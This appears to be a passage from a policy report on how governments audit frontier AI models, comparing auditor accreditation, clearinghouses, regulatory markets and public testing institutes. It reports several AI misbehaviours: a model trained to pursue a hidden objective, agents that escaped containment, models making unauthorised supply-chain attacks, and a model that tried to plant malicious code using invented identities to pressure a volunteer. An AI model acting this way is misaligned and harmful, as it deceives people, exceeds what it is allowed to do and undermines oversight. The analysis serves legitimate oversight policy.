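|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | The developer | Mostly readers of what it publishes | The developer can limit access or end it |
| Accreditation alone | The developer, from an approved list | The accrediting body | The developer can still pick the most lenient |
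| Public "auditor of auditors" | Usually the developer | A non-profit with government-approved standards | Its leaders may face political pressure |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, under government oversight | Developers may opt out |
| State-licensed private regulators | The developer | The government that grants the licence | Regulators may compete by being lenient |

Accreditation means a recognised body confirms an auditor's competence. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors by tier and specialty, so an organisation might qualify to assess biological risk but not computer security. In such a new field, hiding a flaw in a model and checking whether the auditor finds it is a better test of skill than a written exam.

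In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could use the model only as an ordinary customer would, without access to its internal workings or training data.

An official who doesn't understand the models could still mark an exam in which auditors search them for planted flaws, because whoever planted the flaws knows the answers. Suppose a good auditor finds each flaw 90% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, independently. If the exam has ten flaws and the pass mark is eight, a good auditor passes about 93% of the time and a poor one about 5%. The exam would not show whether an auditor will report the flaws it finds when a paying client would prefer it didn't.

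Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the firms that audit American companies. The new body would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. A small public staff would then need to judge only a handful of auditors rather than every model.

Such a body is now harder to protect from politicians in the United States. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old rule that let Congress shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, as Caputo (2026) recounts in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. A non-profit would have some independence from the White House, but the agency that approved its standards would not.

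In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists expects this change to erode neutral technical oversight by government agencies and proposes using private auditors instead. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors, oversee them and assign them to developers. Industry fees would pay for the audits and help new auditors enter the market. The proposal combines several parts of the Gujarat reforms and is the only one of the four designs that prevents developers from choosing their auditors.

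The fee scheme would be opt-in, however, so a developer with something to hide could stay out and keep hiring its own assessors. With about five frontier developers, even one absence would leave a large gap. Congress could close it by making membership a condition of selling models to the government or of releasing them at all. Neutral assignment would also achieve little if only two or three organisations were qualified to carry out the assessments.

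The most ambitious design hands much of regulation itself to private bodies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets*. It would work roughly like this:

1. The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those outcomes.
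3. Every developer must buy regulation from one of them, but may choose which.
4. The private regulators write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find cheaper or better methods.
5. The government measures the outcomes and takes away the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Competition among private regulators might produce better testing methods than a civil service could, and these regulators could pay their staff what developers pay. The government would only need to judge whether the results were acceptable, without knowing how to test a model itself. Some recent bills, including the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, borrow parts of the idea. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general approve private certifiers and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits.

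A system that lets developers choose among licensed regulators depends on the government's ability to judge those regulators by their results. The government could do this for self-driving cars by counting crashes, and for common misuse of chatbots, such as fraud, if victims report it. But until the first AI catastrophe happened, lenient and strict regulators would have equally clean records on catastrophes, and developers would have good reason to choose a lenient one. The government would have to judge regulators in other ways, such as planting flaws for them to find and repeating their tests without warning, and it would need some skilled testers of its own to do that.

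## Public testing institutes that advise regulators

A government can place skilled testers in a public institute that examines models and reports its findings, while a separate regulator holds the legal power to decide what developers must do. Developers neither choose nor pay the testers, and one institute can serve several regulators that could not each recruit a team. The drawback is that the institute cannot order developers to fix the problems it finds, and the regulator has to accept much of the technical argument on trust.

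### How nuclear regulators use separate experts

Nuclear regulators have for decades relied on separate expert bodies, called technical support organisations. Germany's GRS is a non-profit company owned partly by the federal government and partly by the TÜV inspection companies. Belgium's Bel V is a subsidiary of the regulator. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety requirements, a regulator may take outside advice but remains responsible for the decision, and is expected to keep enough expertise of its own to judge that advice.

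France had one of the clearest separations between expert advice and regulatory decisions. Until 2002 many of its nuclear safety experts worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, which also developed reactors. The government then moved them to an independent institute, IRSN, which grew to about 1,700 staff, while the regulator, ASN, had about 500. When the power company EDF wanted to make an important change at a reactor, it sent its safety analysis to ASN, and ASN put specific questions to IRSN. IRSN's engineers questioned EDF, did their own calculations where needed, and wrote an opinion with recommendations, which ASN considered before making the decision.

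France's nuclear regulator, ASN, could reject advice from its expert institute, IRSN, but could not easily hide doing so, because a 2015 law required IRSN to publish its opinions. Anyone could compare an opinion with the decision that followed. Even a journalist who knew nothing about reactor steel could notice if, for example, IRSN had asked for six repairs and ASN had ordered two.

In February 2023 the French government announced that it would merge most of IRSN, the public institute that advised on nuclear safety, into ASN, the nuclear regulator. France was planning new reactors and extending the lives of old ones, and supporters argued that one organisation would handle cases faster, pool scarce specialists and communicate more consistently in an emergency. They could also point to the American and British nuclear regulators, which keep much of their expertise in-house.

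Opponents of the merger, including many IRSN staff, who went on strike, feared that experts would soften their findings if they worked for the people making the decision. They also expected the public to see less of the disagreement between experts and decision-makers, and thought the reorganisation would distract or drive away specialists as the workload was rising. The National Assembly rejected the plan in March 2023. Parliament passed a revised version in 2024, and the merged authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025.

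The 2024 law kept a weaker form of the separation by generally requiring different people to assess a file and to prepare the decision on it. ASNR is less than two years old, too new for anyone to judge whether its decisions have become faster or its experts more timid. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that the safety record may never provide an answer.

### Britain's institute without a regulator

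Britain has an expert body but no AI regulator for it to advise. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is a research organisation inside a government department that aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its budget is about $80 million a year, judging by a comparison with the American centre in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

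AISI depends on agreements with developers for access to models. It signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. It describes its work on model security with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. Developers have sometimes let AISI turn off the filters that block dangerous requests, which ordinary customers cannot do.

Under the agreements, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. But they warn that AISI's early access to models has been under threat because it depends on the developers' goodwill.

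### One evaluation, from test to publication

AISI's December 2026 report on hacking ability shows what such an institute can do. AISI used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into.

AISI needed a harder range because models had caught up with the old one. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the replacement, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness, so a model had to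 find a way in that the designers did not know about.

From 10 to 13 November, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards turned off. It also tested two older OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
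| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 78%. That is still very high, but it applies only to this network. Nobody was defending the network during the test, so a company with an alert security team might do better. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within days of the test and rated the model's hacking ability as "Critical". Under OpenAI's policy, a model can earn that rating by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI published its findings on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and a technical report, and concluded that they supported the rating.

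AISI therefore confirmed what the developer had already admitted. The arrangement would face a harder test if a developer called its model safe and AISI found that it was not.

The evaluation also covered only one of the safety claims behind the release. AISI tested what the model could do with its safeguards off, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the model behaves with them on. The public version's safety depends mostly on how well the safeguards work. An official could see this limit by reading the test conditions, without understanding any of the attacks.

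At the median prices, the 23 successful runs would have cost less than $7,000. Nearly all the expense was in the skilled work done beforehand, and the models beat the range the first time they tried it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A non-specialist regulator could afford to repeat the test but could not design it or the next one. Because each test is soon out of date, a regulator that relies on an institute needs the institute to keep its team.

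### When the institute finds a problem

AISI can tell the developer privately what it has found. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems are in wide use. AISI can also warn the people at risk. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences. AISI's figures also reach Parliament. In September, the minister for AI reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*).

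A developer that disagrees with AISI can still release its model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company reach different conclusions. It lists gaps in British law, including the lack of a right of access to models and of a power to halt their deployment.

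AISI has some influence over developers because it can publish findings that embarrass them. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, released less than four weeks earlier, made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. OpenAI still gave AISI early access to its next model in November, so an institute does not always lose access after criticising a developer. But outsiders cannot see what AISI chose not to publish, so they cannot tell whether it withholds its most damaging findings to stay on good terms with developers.

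Making AISI a regulator would solve the problem of access, but developers may be less frank with a body that can punish them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Under a compromise modelled on the old French arrangement, a separate regulator could demand access on AISI's behalf and decide what to do about its findings.

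A testing institute also needs someone to check its work. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models with open internet access. In ten of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to press a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no evidence of real-world harm.

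AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been monitoring the runs live. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It then disclosed all this, informed the people affected and planned an independent review by METR, though a reviewer that did not already work with AISI would be more convincing. Evaluators should meet a standard at least as strict as the one for developers, because evaluators run the same models with fewer safeguards.

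### The American centre moves towards the White House

The American centre began much like the British one. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, and leading developers agreed to share details of their models. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release and published the results. The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026.

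In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. In July the centre and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre's public reports had stopped.

Meanwhile the White House was taking a larger role. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally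 to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. A president who wants American companies to lead in AI has a reason to dislike a report that one of their best models is dangerous. If the centre no longer publishes its findings, outsiders would not know that such a report existed.

Others think the centre may gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. This argument has some force, because findings are more useful if they reach people who can act on them, and an obscure team with $10 million a year may be independent only because officials ignore it. A White House official also attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

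So far, though, the centre has lost two directors and no longer speaks publicly, and it has not received the larger budget. The two benefits are also compatible with independence, since a testing body can brief the White House every day and still publish its results, as long as the people it briefs cannot edit them. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed the centre's findings, but a regulator reading them could no longer tell whether they were the testers' own.

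### Two Supreme Court decisions

The Federation of American Scientists regards two recent Supreme Court decisions as new limits on the expertise and independence of federal agencies, though the decisions work in different ways.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, a doctrine under which judges had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means.

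*Loper Bright* weakens an agency's legal interpretations much more than its test results. Suppose Congress required a government test before a developer "deploys" a model, and the regulator took this to include use inside the company. A court could reject that reading, however well the regulator's engineers understood the dangers of internal use. But if the regulator found that a model could break into well-defended networks, judges would still normally ask only whether the evidence supported the finding. Congress can also still give an agency discretion in plain words, for example by letting it set "reasonable" limits. The ruling makes it more important to draft laws carefully, which is hard for AI because technical terms go out of date quickly.

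The June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* weakened the independence of expert agencies by letting presidents dismiss their heads. The case arose when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. If Congress now created an AI regulator and gave its head a seven-year term, the president could still dismiss that person in the first week.

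The two decisions matter more for any stronger American regulator that Congress might create than for CAISI. CAISI makes no binding rules for a court to review, and it lost its first director of the year two months before the Court decided *Slaughter*, so neither decision explains what has happened to it.

### Europe's combined office and its first test

The EU chose to keep testers and enforcers in one institution, the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office has technical staff, and the Commission can demand documents, have a model evaluated, restrict its sale and fine its developer.

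The AI Office faced its first test when agents escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that answers such a request with incomplete or misleading information.

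That sequence shows the advantage of a combined office, whose staff knew enough to recognise an inadequate answer and had the power to insist on a better one. AISI could have recognised the inadequate answer but could not have insisted on a better one. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use of the models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot escape, which an official can ask without being able to build such an environment.

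The process has been slow. More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and OpenAI had released two new flagship models.

The Act's research exemption may also leave the Commission without authority over the incidents. Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The same people said the Commission had asked whether the agents hit any organisations in the EU. Some lawyers doubt that the law extends that far. If they are right, the EU's experts will have strong powers over finished models but few over internal research, the stage when these models caused damage.

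Combining the roles also reduces transparency. The Commission promotes European AI as well as policing it, and its leaders must consider trade relations with Washington. If they dropped the case for such reasons, the public, unlike in France, would have no separate expert opinion to compare with the decision. An alert from the EU's scientific panel would only partly make up for this.

### What protects a testing institute

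A public testing institute would be better able to report what it finds if it had a legal right of access, a duty to publish, fixed funding and secure tenure for its leaders. No existing AI institute has all four protections.

| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office | French nuclear institute, until 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | With developers' consent | With developers' consent | Legal right | Through the regulator's powers |
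| Publication of findings | Frequent, but by choice | Stopped in 2026 | Mostly the Commission's choice | Legal duty for its opinions |
| Money | Government budget | Government budget | Commission budget | State grant and a levy on nuclear operators |

Institutes most need a legal right to test models when a developer has something to hide, because that developer is the least likely to agree to a test. The right should cover internal models and versions without safeguards, and it should not depend on whether the institute's last report was favorable.

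A duty to publish is probably the cheapest protection and the easiest for an outsider to monitor. The law could require the institute to publish, within 60 days of each test, which version it examined, under what conditions, and what it concluded. The institute could keep the details of an attack secret. A minister who wanted to withhold a conclusion would have to sign a public notice that the conclusion existed. Anyone could then compare the number of tests with the number of reports and ask about any that were missing.

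Fixed funding stops a government from cutting an institute's budget the next year because of an awkward finding. A five-year grant would do this, as would a compulsory levy on developers at a rate set by law. Neither guarantees enough money, and a levy gives the institute some financial interest in the industry's growth.

The United States could also use existing federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that these centres assess the classified hacking benchmark that the National Security Agency (NSA) sets and applies. The agencies would still make the final decision, much as ASN did in France. The centres already have staff and secure buildings, and they do not depend on developers for money. But their contracts come from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA,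 so they would be checking the work of their own sponsor's agency.

Secure tenure is the hardest of the four to provide in the United States after *Slaughter*. Congress might avoid this problem by placing the testers in the legislative branch. The head of its audit agency, the GAO, serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that such an official may not exercise executive power, so the testers could not order a developer to halt a release. A body that only tests and reports would not need that power, but it would need a right to examine the models and a regulator elsewhere with the authority to act.

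The strength of all these protections depends on who can remove them. The French government needed nearly two years and two attempts in parliament to absorb an institute established by law, and had to defend its reasons in public. The American administration changed its centre's name, leadership and reporting lines within a few months, without a vote in Congress.
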